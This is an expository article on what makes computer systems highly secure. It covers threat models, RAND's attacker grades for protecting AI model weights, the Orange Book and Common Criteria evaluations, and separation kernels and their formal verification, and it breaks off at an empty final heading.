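# The most secure computer systems and what makes them secure in practice

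## What it means to call a computer system secure

Computer security is the work of keeping computers and the information in them under the control of the people entitled to control them, despite others' attempts to take over. Most of this work defends against ordinary crime. A few systems have to be designed to withstand an opponent with the money, time and skill of a large state. These are the networks on which governments keep secrets, the devices that guard banks' cryptographic keys, the software at the core of military aircraft and, more recently, the data centres where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models.

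Whether a computer system is secure depends on what its owners want from it. Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of a textbook, names four things that have to work together: a policy, which is what the owners mean to achieve; mechanisms, such as locks and ciphers, that carry it out; assurance, which is how far anyone can rely on those mechanisms; and the incentives of the people who guard the system and of those who attack it. A bank's policy might be that every transaction balances and that two managers approve any transaction above $1 million. Good mechanisms cannot make up for a bad policy. Anderson points out that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 got knives past airport screeners who were doing their job, because the rules at the time allowed blades of up to three inches.

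### The basic terms

A *threat model* is a statement of what a system's owners want to protect, whom they want to protect it from, and what they assume the attacker can do. For a bank's bookkeeping system, the main threat is the bank's own staff, who already have logins and know the procedures. Anderson reports that banks dismiss about one percent of branch staff each year, mostly for petty dishonesty.

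The *trusted computing base* (TCB) is the hardware, software and people whose failure alone can break the security of the system. On an ordinary Linux server, it includes the whole kernel, the core program that has unrestricted access to the machine. The kernel has about 20 million lines of code, which Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, estimates contain tens of thousands of bugs. Anderson follows the usage of the US National Security Agency (NSA), in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. Designers of very secure systems therefore try to trust as little as possible. Heiser's own approach, the microkernel, reduces the code with unrestricted access to around ten thousand lines and runs everything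 else as ordinary programs.

*Isolation* keeps parts of a system from reading, changing or disrupting each other except by permitted routes. An attacker who takes over an isolated program that runs the network card does not get access to the files by doing so. Heiser's group, which builds microkernels and so has a stake in the result, examined the known Linux flaws rated critical and concluded that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29 percent of them and made another 55 percent less than critical.

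*Least privilege* is the rule that every program and user should have only the access their job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A hospital applies this rule by letting nurses open only the records of patients their department has treated in the past 90 days.

*Assurance* here means the grounds for believing that a system enforces its policy, as distinct from the features it offers. Two phones may be advertised with the same encryption, but a buyer has more assurance about the one whose code outside experts have read and tried to break.

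Information can also escape through unintended routes. A *covert channel* lets cooperating programs pass information in violation of the security policy. For example, a program with access to secrets could keep the processor busy to signal a one and leave it idle to signal a zero, while a second program that is forbidden to receive anything from it reads the bits by timing its own work. A *side channel* leaks information unintentionally while a system does its normal work, so it requires no cooperating program. For example, an attacker can work out an encryption key by measuring the power that a chip draws while it encrypts.

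### Why "most secure" has no single answer

Whether one computer system is more secure than another depends on the attacker. Attackers on the internet may get nowhere with a company server that is fully updated and carefully configured, but a disloyal administrator can copy its disks in an afternoon, and a thief with a soldering iron can attach wires to its circuit board. The same thief may get nothing out of a tamper-resistant box that stores cryptographic keys, but the box will sign a fraudulent payment for anyone who has stolen a valid login.

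Strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists 38 methods an attacker might use to steal an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that together are the trained model. The methods fall into nine categories and range from attacks on out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover. Many are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Spending more on software defences does nothing about a bribed employee, and protecting one copy of the weights well does not help if a less protected copy exists elsewhere.

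Calling a system secure is ambiguous partly because "system" has several meanings. Anderson finds six in use, from a single component, such as a smartcard, to the whole arrangement of equipment, software, staff, managers and customers. Vendors and evaluators mostly mean the component, but the business that buys it has to deal with the whole arrangement, which can include even an employee's personal computer. According to RAND, the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, started through a flaw in a media program on such a computer. A patch for the flaw had existed for more than two years.

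A testable security claim has to specify the system (including its people), the policy, the attacker and the evidence. The attacker is the hardest of these to define, and RAND's report provides a scale for classifying attackers.

### RAND's five grades of attacker

RAND consulted security experts from government, industry and AI companies in defining five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas. The grades describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can mount an OC4 operation against one target and an OC5 against another.

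| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for the insider, access to sensitive resources | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
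| OC4 | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State powers, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few highest priorities of the most capable states |

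The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several methods of attack feasible at every grade, even OC1. These include using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking employees, and they work because the defender has made a mistake. An OC2 attacker looks for the same kinds of mistake with more skill and patience, and an OC3 group can work on one target for months. An OC4 operation can also recruit staff, enter buildings and tap communications, and the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 such operations a year. RAND found eight methods of attack that are probably out of reach below OC4 and feasible at OC4 or OC5. An OC5 operation can also use techniques that public researchers have not yet discovered.

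Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the grades. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs, an SL2 system most OC2 operations, an SL3 system criminal syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system most OC4 operations. An SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations, which is a weaker claim than those for the lower levels. RAND attached a benchmark set of measures to each level. SL1 and SL2 consist largely of standard good practice done thoroughly. SL3 restricts who can reach the weights and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and moves critical protections from software into hardware. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

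The scale is rough, especially towards the top. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on the highest levels ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Insiders share a grade with criminal gangs only because defending against either costs about the same. The defences differ, so a company can be ready for a gang and still have no defence against its own engineer. RAND also assumed that a state attacker would be foreign and working in secret, but a company has a harder problem if its own government is willing to use its powers against it.

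Security also depends on how many times an attacker tries, and RAND's feasibility scores apply only to a single operation. If a system defeats nine operations in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

AI may make the numbers of people and dollars in RAND's table out of date, though the grades would still describe degrees of capability. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) lists the difficulty of assembling enough experts as one reason cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting strategic effects, and asks what AI agents, programs that pursue goals on their own, will change. If agents can replace those experts, ten people with a modest budget may be able to mount an attack that RAND's table says takes a hundred.

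### Three hard cases

A computer that is switched off and locked in a vault is, as the old joke has it, the most secure if the policy requires only secrecy and the attacker works remotely. It is much less secure against a burglar. Anderson notes that an abrasive wheel will cut into a bank's safe in minutes, and that the effective protection is the alarm and the people who respond to it. Everyone who knows the combination is also part of the TCB. Most owners also want availability, meaning that rightful users get the service when they need it, and a machine that is off provides none. Comparing the security of two systems makes sense only if they do the same job.

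A certified product can still be insecure for its owner. Suppose a laboratory has certified a smartcard against attackers who send it malicious commands, and a thief recovers the key by measuring the card's power use instead. The laboratory made no mistake, because it checked the card against its *security target*, the document that details how a product will enforce its policy, and this one did not cover power measurement. Anderson writes that many systems won praise or certificates for their hardware and then broke badly when someone ran a particular application on them or used them in a way the designers had not foreseen. A certificate is useful to buyers whose threats match those in the security target, and they have to check that for themselves.

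Security is hardest to judge when a system has no proof, no certificate and no publicly known break. Strong attackers may have tried and failed, none may have tried, or one may have succeeded and kept quiet. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by the most advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Attackers reportedly used Heartbleed, a flaw in software that many websites rely on to encrypt their traffic, for months before its disclosure in 2014. A clean record is stronger evidence of security when the target is valuable and a break would be hard to hide, as when money goes missing. A system with only a clean record may well be secure, but its owners lack assurance and can honestly claim only that it is unbroken as far as anyone knows.

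### Kinds of evidence

Evidence for security comes in five main kinds, and each has its own blind spot.

In an evaluation, independent assessors compare a product with its security target. They can show that the promised mechanisms exist and that the developers worked carefully, but a buyer learns little from the evaluation about uses and threats outside the target.

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. It rules out every behaviour the specification forbids, including those no tester would think of, but it doesn't cover anything outside the specification. seL4 was the first operating-system kernel to have such a proof for its actual code, but Heiser says the proof leaves out timing, which many covert channels use.

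A hired team of attackers can show that a system has a vulnerability, but if they find none, the owners learn only that those people failed with the time and access they had. RAND's benchmark for SL3 therefore includes testing by an elite outside team that can see the design and the code.

The price of an exploit, a working method of attacking a particular product, roughly indicates how much skilled effort it takes to break into that product. RAND uses the example of a $500,000 attack on the Chrome browser to explain why this price is misleading when the attacker is a state. A state that already has the attack can reuse it on the next target for much less. The price also doesn't account for bribing an administrator, which may cost less than the exploit.

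A system's record in use shows how it fares with real users and real attackers, but that record includes only the breaches that someone noticed and reported.

### The families of system

*Security Engineering* (Anderson, 2020) traces designs built on trustworthy cryptographic components to several backgrounds, including government, where the philosophy is to shrink the trusted computing base (TCB), and banking. Most of the systems below draw on at least one of these two.

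- Security kernels put the decisions about who may access what into one small program, which governments then evaluate, today mostly under an international scheme called the Common Criteria.
- Separation kernels make one computer behave like several separate ones joined only by listed connections; Zhao, Sanán and colleagues (2017), in *High-Assurance Separation Kernels*, compared twenty of them, and wherever they could find a size it was under ten thousand lines of code.
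- Formally verified software comes with a proof that its code meets its specification.
- Hardware security modules store cryptographic keys and use them without releasing them.
- Air-gapped networks have no connection to less trusted systems, and where data must cross, a data diode physically lets it pass in one direction only.
- Two-person control and similar practices stop any one employee from performing a critical action alone.
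- The best phones and cloud servers put special security hardware into products that companies make by the million.
- Secure AI data centres are the newest family, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes building them from older parts: strict partitions, data diodes and formally verified protocols.

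## Small security kernels and government evaluation

Security kernels grew out of a request that the US Air Force could not meet. Its Military Airlift Command carried mostly unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally had to classify a mission. By 1970 the command wanted to handle both kinds of mission on one mainframe and let people without security clearances keep using it. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015), a Defense Department task force had just advised that no computer of the time could do this safely.

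Break-in tests supported the task force. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the official test teams always seemed to get in. Patching didn't help much, because the patches introduced new flaws, and testers found a repaired system easier to penetrate the second time.

### The reference monitor

In 1972 the Air Force convened a panel of experts, whose report carries the name of James Anderson (not the textbook's author). They proposed to put every decision about access into a single mechanism, the *reference monitor*, which had to meet three requirements:

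- It is always invoked, so no program can reach any data without a check.
- It is tamper-proof.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Each requirement determines part of the design. For the check to always run, it has to sit beneath all other programs, so that none of them can reach memory or the disk another way. Making it tamper-proof requires hardware with a privileged mode that ordinary programs can't enter. To make complete analysis possible, the designers have to move everything unrelated to access, including most of the operating system, out of the mechanism. What remains is a *security kernel*. Supporters claimed that if honest people wrote the kernel, secrets would be safe even if an enemy wrote the rest of the operating system. The panel also held that any program exempt from the checks counts as part of the mechanism and has to meet the same standard.

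Smallness was the hardest requirement to keep. Designers have to trust even the scheduler, which decides what program runs next and doesn't enforce access rules, because it handles programs at every level of secrecy and two programs can use it to signal to each other. By the end of the 1970s, many researchers had replaced the term "security kernel" with "trusted computing base" (TCB), which didn't imply that the trusted part was small. Schaefer thinks this amounted to abandoning the third requirement.

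### Two rules for classified files

These kernels enforced *multilevel security*, a policy under which one computer holds information at several classifications and shows each user only what their clearance allows. Bell and LaPadula (1973) expressed the policy mathematically in *Secure Computer Systems*. In their model, every program and file has a label, such as Secret or Top Secret. A program may not read a file with a higher label than its own ("no read up") or write to a file with a lower one ("no write down").

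Suppose a computer holds a Secret file of convoy routes and a Top Secret file of agents' names. A clerk working at Secret can read and edit the routes but can't open the file of names. An analyst working at Top Secret can read both files but can change only the names.

The ban on writing down guards against malicious software that a loyal analyst might run unknowingly. Suppose a spy has altered the analyst's text editor so that it secretly copies whatever she opens into the Secret file, where the clerk can read it. On an ordinary computer, the copy succeeds because the editor has all of her permissions. Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, the kernel blocks the copy because a Top Secret program may not write to a Secret file. Users can't switch this rule off, so it is called *mandatory access control*. Under the more familiar *discretionary access control*, a file's owner decides who may see it.

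The rules make some legitimate work harder. The analyst can't write a harmless Secret memo without first leaving her Top Secret session. On ADEPT-50, an earlier military system with a related policy, a new file took on the highest classification of anything its author had opened during the session, and Schaefer found that users in the Pentagon couldn't reopen files they had just written. According to Lipner, a system based on the Bell–LaPadula model proved almost unusable in a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with military email. Designers coped by exempting some "trusted" programs from the rules, but every exemption weakened the mathematical argument.

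The rules also do not stop covert channels. The altered editor could still signal to a Secret program by changing the amount of free disk space, an example from *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001).

### The Orange Book

At first the government paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s the Defense Department decided to grade commercial products instead, hoping that manufacturers would compete for good grades. It published its criteria in August 1983, and people called them the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. A centre at the NSA evaluated the products free of charge.

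The requirements below follow the official summary, which the US National Research Council reprinted in *The Orange Book* (1991). The counts come from Lipner's yearly figures and include repeat evaluations of the same product.

| Class | What it added | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing: for products that failed to reach a higher class | – |
| C1 | Discretionary access control | 1 |
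| C2 | Individual logins and a record of each user's security-relevant actions | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control over some users and files | 28 |
| B2 | Mandatory control over everything, a formal policy model, attention to covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A TCB that meets the reference monitor's three requirements | 5 |
| A1 | Formal specification and verification of the design | 4 |

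An A1 system had the same features as a B3 system, but its developers had to provide more evidence that it was secure. They had to write the security policy as a mathematical model, write a formal specification of the TCB's top-level design, and show that the design satisfied the model. They also had to control every change to the design and code, and protect the product from alteration on its way to customers. A1 did not require a proof about the code itself. Early drafts had an A2 class that did, but the drafters removed it because nobody could yet meet it.

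### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, whose VAX minicomputers were widely used in the 1980s, made the most ambitious commercial attempt at A1. Karger, Zurko and colleagues describe it in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (1990). Digital wanted a kernel that met every A1 requirement, ran on its standard machines with changes only to their microcode (the processor's built-in low-level instructions), and ran customers' existing software at an acceptable speed.

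Digital first considered writing a new kernel with a layer on top that imitated VMS, its main operating system. That layer would have cost about as much to develop as VMS itself, and Digital would have had to revise it every time VMS changed. So the engineers built a virtual-machine monitor, a program that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine ran its own nearly unmodified copy of VMS or of Digital's version of Unix. The kernel only had to imitate the VAX hardware, which was simpler than an operating system and changed less often.

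This also simplified the security policy. The kernel put a label on each virtual machine and each virtual disk and applied the Bell–LaPadula rules to those, so it didn't have to track individual files and programs. A user who broke into the operating system of one virtual machine gained nothing outside it, except a chance to affect other virtual machines that shared a disk with it.

A VAX had four levels of privilege, VMS used all four, and the kernel needed the most privileged one for itself. The engineers therefore ran the top two levels of each virtual machine together in the real machine's second level. This removed the barrier between those two levels inside a virtual machine, but it did not weaken security, because VMS already let programs cross that barrier at will. For input and output, imitating every instruction that touched a device would have made the kernel slow, so each virtual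 machine instead recorded the input or output it needed and made a single call to the kernel. This required new device drivers for both operating systems, which took a few engineer-years to write.

The engineers arranged the kernel in layers. In a strictly layered design, each layer relies only on those beneath it, so reviewers can check the bottom layer alone and then work upwards. They left out features common in other virtual-machine monitors, such as debugging one virtual machine from another, to keep the code simple. To meet the A1 rules, they wrote specifications in the formal language Ina Jo and worked on proofs about them. They also followed strict procedures for every change.

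Karger and colleagues report that their team of about 40 engineers and managers did all of the kernel's software development in virtual machines running on it, and found it responsive and reliable enough to meet their deadlines. This is decent evidence that a security kernel could support ordinary office and programming work, though it doesn't show how much speed was lost.

Digital began planning better security for the VAX in mid-1979, and in 1990 the kernel was still in the design-analysis phase of its A1 evaluation. Digital cancelled the evaluation that year because, according to Lipner, the market was insufficient. The engineers had foreseen this problem, and their paper cites the "limited market" for A1 systems and the likelihood of export controls among the reasons for deciding against imitating VMS.

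### The systems that reached A1

Smith counts three products that completed A1 evaluations. Honeywell designed SCOMP to sit between users' terminals and a mainframe running Multics, a time-sharing system that Air Force testers had broken into. Honeywell later gave SCOMP its own Unix-like operating system. Gemini's GEMSOS earned its rating as a network component that enforced mandatory access control. Boeing's MLS LAN was a local network that carried data at several classifications. All three were expensive and specialised, and hardly anyone outside defence bought them.

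Smith's own company built a fourth system, LOCK, to A1 standards under a government contract, and kept unusually good records. Fewer than 1,000 lines of LOCK's code ran in the processor's most privileged mode, but the whole TCB, at 115,887 lines, was no longer small. LOCK ran at about 97 percent of the speed of the manufacturer's ordinary Unix system, partly because a separate processor made the access decisions.

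The formal work added 58 percent to the cost of LOCK's security-critical software and uncovered 68 percent of the flaws found in the critical security mechanisms. The company later turned LOCK into a product, a guard that passes email between military networks of different classifications. Only 14 percent of the flaws found in that project were of a kind that formal methods could detect. Formal work was useful where the policy was a mathematical rule about labels, but most of what can go wrong in a working mail system lies outside that rule.

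### The Common Criteria

Other countries had set up their own schemes, and by the 1990s vendors had to pay for separate evaluations in America and Europe. Governments replaced the American and European schemes with the Common Criteria at the end of the decade. When Lipner wrote, 17 countries carried out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

The Orange Book had fixed features and assurance together in each class. The Common Criteria separates them. A *protection profile* lists the threats and requirements for a whole type of product, such as firewalls, and is usually the work of a government agency or a group of buyers. The security target covers one product, and its vendor often writes it by filling in a protection profile. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) then describes how thoroughly the evaluators checked the claims in the security target:

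| Level | Depth of checking |
|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functional testing |
| EAL2 | Testing informed by the product's basic design |
| EAL3 | More methodical testing, with checks on how the developers work |
| EAL4 | Review of the detailed design and at least some source code; about the limit for a product not designed with evaluation in mind |
| EAL5 | A design described in semi-formal notation |
| EAL6 | Semi-formal verification of the design |
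| EAL7 | Formal verification of the design |

The level doesn't measure how much the vendor claimed. A vendor can reach EAL7 with a proof about one small function, or EAL4 with a security target that assumes the hard threats are absent. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 against a protection profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts at a breach. Few machines on the internet operate under those conditions, and Schaefer noted that Windows 2000 needed regular security patches to cope with malicious software. He prefers the Orange Book's fixed classes because he thinks even sophisticated buyers struggle to compare products that each meet slightly different requirements.

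Governments also lost confidence in evaluation. From the late 1990s, independent researchers showed that evaluated products resisted attack no better than unevaluated ones. The member countries eventually replaced most detailed design reviews with narrow tests of specified features. In 2014 the American scheme announced that evaluating whole operating systems did not improve security enough to justify the cost.

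### Why so few people bought high assurance

Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before its release, now considers it on balance a failure. Schaefer, who helped write it, blames the way the government applied it. Both say evaluators and vendors disagreed about what the criteria required. The Orange Book's authors found that they disagreed about what their own words meant, so evaluators had to settle each ambiguity through a formal interpretation, which took anywhere from weeks to years. These interpretations tended to add requirements. An evaluator in 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Some vendors gave up when the hardware became obsolete before the evaluation ended. The centre devised a quicker way to re-rate updated products, but in Schaefer's time its staff couldn't agree on how to apply it at B2 or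 above.

The problem was worse because vendors could get credit for a well-built kernel only if they also supplied every feature in the class, including mandatory labels that commercial customers neither needed nor used. KVM/370, a security kernel for IBM mainframes, had the architecture and formal verification for A1, but according to Schaefer it would have received a D because it couldn't distinguish individual users within a virtual machine.

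Defenders of high assurance reply that buyers were never made to require it. When the government finally imposed a rule in 1987, it required only C2 for systems handling national security information. Schaefer describes an Air Force project that tried to specify a B2 operating system. The procurement officer refused to allow the requirement, calling it anticompetitive because Multics was the only B2 system on the approved list. Under such rules, the first company to reach a high class could not count on its rating to bring in any sales.

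The argument has some merit, because a purchasing rule would have created sales, but it would not have made the labels easier to work with or the evaluations faster. The evaluation counts can't settle how much a rule would have helped. Evaluators completed 20 C2 evaluations after 1990, but they also completed 24 at B1, which no rule required. Some vendors may have chosen B1 because it also satisfied the C2 rule. Some buyers did ask for high assurance, and sometimes for too much. Contracts called for A1 where Schaefer thought B1 would do, and one demanded A2, which didn't exist. The hardest fact for the defenders to explain is that the evaluation centre's own director and most of its office chiefs wouldn't use the commercial products on their own approved list.

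This evidence does not show that small kernels fail to protect what they guard. The evaluated products that did badly under attack were commercial ones, and about four in five Orange Book evaluations were at C2 or B1, well below the classes that required a real reference monitor. A1 systems were so rare that there is little evidence either way from their use. The evidence does count against what the government bundled with high assurance: a slow evaluation, a fixed list of features, and a policy that made daily work miserable. Separation kernels keep the kernel small and leave out the classification labels.

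## Separation kernels

The security kernels of the 1970s kept needing exemptions from their own rules. In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), Rushby blamed this on the idea that a kernel should impose one policy on the whole system.

One of his examples is printing. On a multilevel computer, the program that manages the print queue has to read files at every classification, so it runs at the highest level. If the queued files had the highest label too, users with lower clearances couldn't check on their own print jobs, so each file keeps its owner's label. But the queue program can't delete a file with a lower label after printing it, because deleting counts as writing, and the security rules forbid writing to a lower level. The designers have to exempt the program from this rule. On KSOS, a security kernel of the time, the exempt programs also included backup tools and parts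 of the network software.

Exempt programs belong to the TCB, but it wasn't clear what anyone should prove about them. The Bell–LaPadula model allowed for them but gave no way to show that an exemption was justified.

The ACCAT Guard, which passed messages between a highly classified system and a less classified one, suited its kernel even less. Messages going up went straight through, while a security officer read each message going down before releasing it. The Guard ran on KSOS, which lets information flow only upwards, so all the risky downward traffic went through programs exempt from that rule. Verifying those programs took far more resources than planned.

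### Separate boxes on one processor

Rushby's alternative starts with a system that has no kernel. Each user and each service has a physically separate computer, and wires connect only the computers that need to communicate. Most of these computers don't need to be trusted, because they have no direct wire to anyone who shouldn't see their data. A few, such as a shared file server or print server, make security decisions, and each can have rules suited to its function. A print server has to put the right classification on each print job's cover page and keep two jobs from mixing.

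A computer for every component is often too expensive, so Rushby proposed a "separation kernel" that makes one processor behave like a set of separate computers wired together. The argument is that the separate computers are secure as long as the wiring is correct and the few trusted components work correctly. The shared machine is then equally secure if no component can distinguish its share of the processor from a computer of its own. The kernel contains no classification rules, so no component needs an exemption from them.

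Rushby expected sceptics to object that the trusted components depend on each other. The print server needs the file server's permission to delete queued files, and both need to know who has logged in, so nobody can check either one entirely in isolation. He replied that a conventional system has the same dependencies, but they are harder to see. That seems right, but it also means that a separation kernel only makes clear which components are trusted, without making them correct. The premise about indistinguishability has caused more trouble in practice, because timing often reveals to a program what others on the same processor are doing.

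### An encryption device

Rushby's main illustration is a device that sits between a computer and a network and encrypts what the computer sends. It has four parts:

- The *red* side receives unencrypted packets from the computer.
- The encryptor turns their contents into ciphertext.
- The *black* side sends the results over the network.
- A censor sits on a bypass that connects red to black directly.

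The device needs the bypass because the two sides have to exchange packet headers, which travel unencrypted. The red software is too large to verify, so the designers have to assume it might send secrets through the bypass. The censor blocks anything that doesn't look like a legitimate header. The red side could still leak a few bits through its choice among valid headers, but Rushby thought a fairly simple censor could reduce such leaks to an acceptable rate.

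This device's policy is that data from red may reach black only through the encryptor or the censor. This is hard to express with labels such as Secret and Top Secret. If the components are separate boxes, the policy means that no other wire runs between red and black.

### Noninterference

The computer scientists Goguen and Meseguer gave this kind of requirement a general mathematical form, called *noninterference*. Let a history *h* be any finite list of actions by a system's components, in order. Let *h*∖A be the same list without any of component A's actions, and let view_B(*h*) be everything component B can observe after the system has started up and carried out *h*. Then A does not interfere with B if

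view_B(*h*) = view_B(*h*∖A) for every history *h*.

B can't detect whether A did anything. This holds even if an attacker wrote A's software, because the property covers those histories too.

There are infinitely many histories, so nobody can check them one at a time. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, describes Goguen and Meseguer's technique for reducing the problem to single steps, which they called *unwinding*. Call two states of the machine "alike" if B can't distinguish them. It is enough to prove two facts:

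- Any action by A leaves the machine in a state that is alike to the previous one.
- Any other action, starting from two alike states, produces two alike states.

To see why, suppose *h* and *h*∖A run side by side from the same starting state. When A acts, only the machine running *h* changes, and B's view does not. When any other component acts, both machines change, but B's view of each remains the same as its view of the other. So B's view is the same at the end of both runs.

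This definition is too strict for the encryption device. Suppose red passes a packet to the encryptor, which encrypts it, and black sends it. Without red's packet, black would have had nothing to send. Red therefore interferes with black, even though the device is working as intended.

*Intransitive noninterference* is a version of the property that permits listed channels. It removes only those red actions whose effects could not have passed through the encryptor or the censor. In the history above, the encryptor acts after red, so red's action stays in and black may see the result. If black acts immediately after red, red's action is removed, and black must see exactly what it would have seen if red had done nothing. Suppose the kernel switches the processor from red to black and leaves plaintext in a register. Black can read the plaintext in the full history but not in the shortened one,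 so the proof fails.

### Proof of separability

Rushby's 1981 method handles permitted channels by cutting them. In software, a channel is ultimately a piece of memory, X, that one component writes and another reads. The verifier replaces X with two pieces, X1 for the writer and X2 for the reader, so the reader no longer receives what the writer writes. If the two components are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them. The proof is indirect because it applies to a slightly altered kernel, and it works only if the verifier fully understands how the alteration affects the kernel.

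Showing that the components are isolated requires six conditions, given here for a component called Red:

- An operation that the kernel carries out for Red has the same effect, as Red sees it, as it would on a private machine.
- That operation changes nothing that any other component sees.
- When one of Red's devices acts, the effect on Red depends only on that action and on Red's own state.
- Other components' devices can't change Red's state.
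- The output of Red's devices depends only on Red's state.
- Red's next operation depends only on Red's state.

The conditions about devices were an advance on the standard technique of the time, which tracked the data that each operation touched. That technique couldn't deal with interrupts, the signals that make the processor pause its work to handle a device. It also rejected switching between two components, because a switch has to save one component's registers and load the other's. Rushby's conditions allow the switch as long as neither component can read the other's values. None of the six conditions limits how long Red waits between operations, so the method does not cover timing, and neither does the later proof of the seL4 kernel.

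### How the kernels keep programs apart

Rushby's working example was the Secure User Environment, or SUE, which Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment built for a PDP-11 minicomputer. It used only about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. A much newer example is Muen, an open-source kernel for Intel processors, which Rueegsegger and Buerki (2024) describe in *Muen Separation Kernel*. Both are small mainly because people make most decisions before the machine starts.

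SUE permanently assigned each component a region of memory. Muen's users write a policy file that lists the hardware, the components and what each component may use. Muen's tools turn this file into page tables, which the processor uses to determine what memory a program can reach. The kernel switches between sets of tables but never edits them, and they aren't in its address space.

SUE let each component run until it gave up the processor. Muen follows a fixed, repeating timetable. Each entry gives one group of components, called a partition, a turn of set length, so a busy partition can't take time from another.

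**Channels.** Two Muen components can share memory only if the policy file allows it, and the file specifies which one writes and which one reads. The tools check the file for errors such as giving a component access to sensitive system memory.

**Devices.** Many devices, such as network cards, use direct memory access (DMA) to write to memory without going through the processor. On older machines, DMA bypassed the page tables. SUE banned DMA. Muen relies on an IOMMU, hardware that checks each device's memory accesses against the policy.

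All this makes a separation kernel less flexible. A component that needs more memory than its owner planned for can't get it while the system is running. That is acceptable in a radio or a flight computer, which does the same job every day, but would be a nuisance on an office computer.

### The evaluation of INTEGRITY-178B

Aircraft makers were early users of separation kernels. Zhao and colleagues trace this to the 1990s, when the industry began running several functions on shared computers. A fault in a minor program must not make a critical one miss its deadline, and preventing this requires the same strict division of memory and time as keeping data secret. Green Hills Software, an American company, had written INTEGRITY-178B for aircraft and then sought a security certificate for it too.

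The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate set the requirements in 2007 in its *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*. A commercial laboratory did most of the evaluation, and the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the government body in charge of American evaluations, issued the certificate on 1 September 2008.

Richards (2010), in *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel*, explains the mathematical part. The analysts rewrote the kernel's C code as a model in the language of ACL2, a program that checks proofs. They made the model match the code line by line as far as possible, so that reviewers could compare the two by hand. For every item of data in the kernel, they then listed the other items that could influence its next value. The theorem they had to prove was

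system(state) = system*(lists, state).

The left side is the kernel's next state. The right side is the result of computing each item separately, using only the inputs on its list. If the two are always equal, the lists include every flow of information. Lists that included everything would also satisfy the theorem, so people still have to compare the lists with the policy to determine whether the flows are acceptable.

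The analysts couldn't know what software customers would run, so their model allowed any sequence of system calls. The proof did not cover the code that deals directly with the processor and circuit board. Reviewers checked that code by hand against a list of good practices, such as avoiding arithmetic on memory addresses. The proof also relied on the kernel starting in a secure state, for which the company supplied separate evidence.

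NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) describes the testing. Green Hills's automated tests exercised every instruction and branch of the code. The laboratory reran them all but added few of its own, mostly for the configuration tools. NSA staff then attacked the system with the same kinds of tools the laboratory had used and some they had developed themselves, and concluded that it would resist a highly capable attacker.

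People, including Richards, often describe this certificate as EAL6+, meaning EAL6 with some stricter requirements. In 2020 the company's marketing director was still calling the product the only operating system certified at EAL6 or higher. According to NIAP, which used the term "High Robustness", the product technically meets no EAL because the profile replaced many of the standard requirements with its own. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues (2010), who helped write the profile, called its mention of EAL6+ an editorial oversight. The evaluation was still unusually demanding, but buyers can't use EAL numbers to compare this product with others.

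The certificate covered one version of the software on one circuit board with one model of processor. It did not cover device drivers running with kernel privileges. It also assumed that the owner protected the hardware physically and that a trained, trusted person wrote the configuration. The most generous assumption was that if the system had covert channels, its programs were trustworthy enough to outweigh the risk that they would use them. An owner who runs software from an untrusted source doesn't meet that condition.

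In 2008 NIAP reported that the board's security did not depend on other devices plugged into the same connector. In a 2011 validation report on newer software for the same model of board, NIAP stated that the owner might have to trust some of those devices. The first evaluation, despite its mathematics, had overstated the board's independence from other hardware.

### Other kernels and where they run

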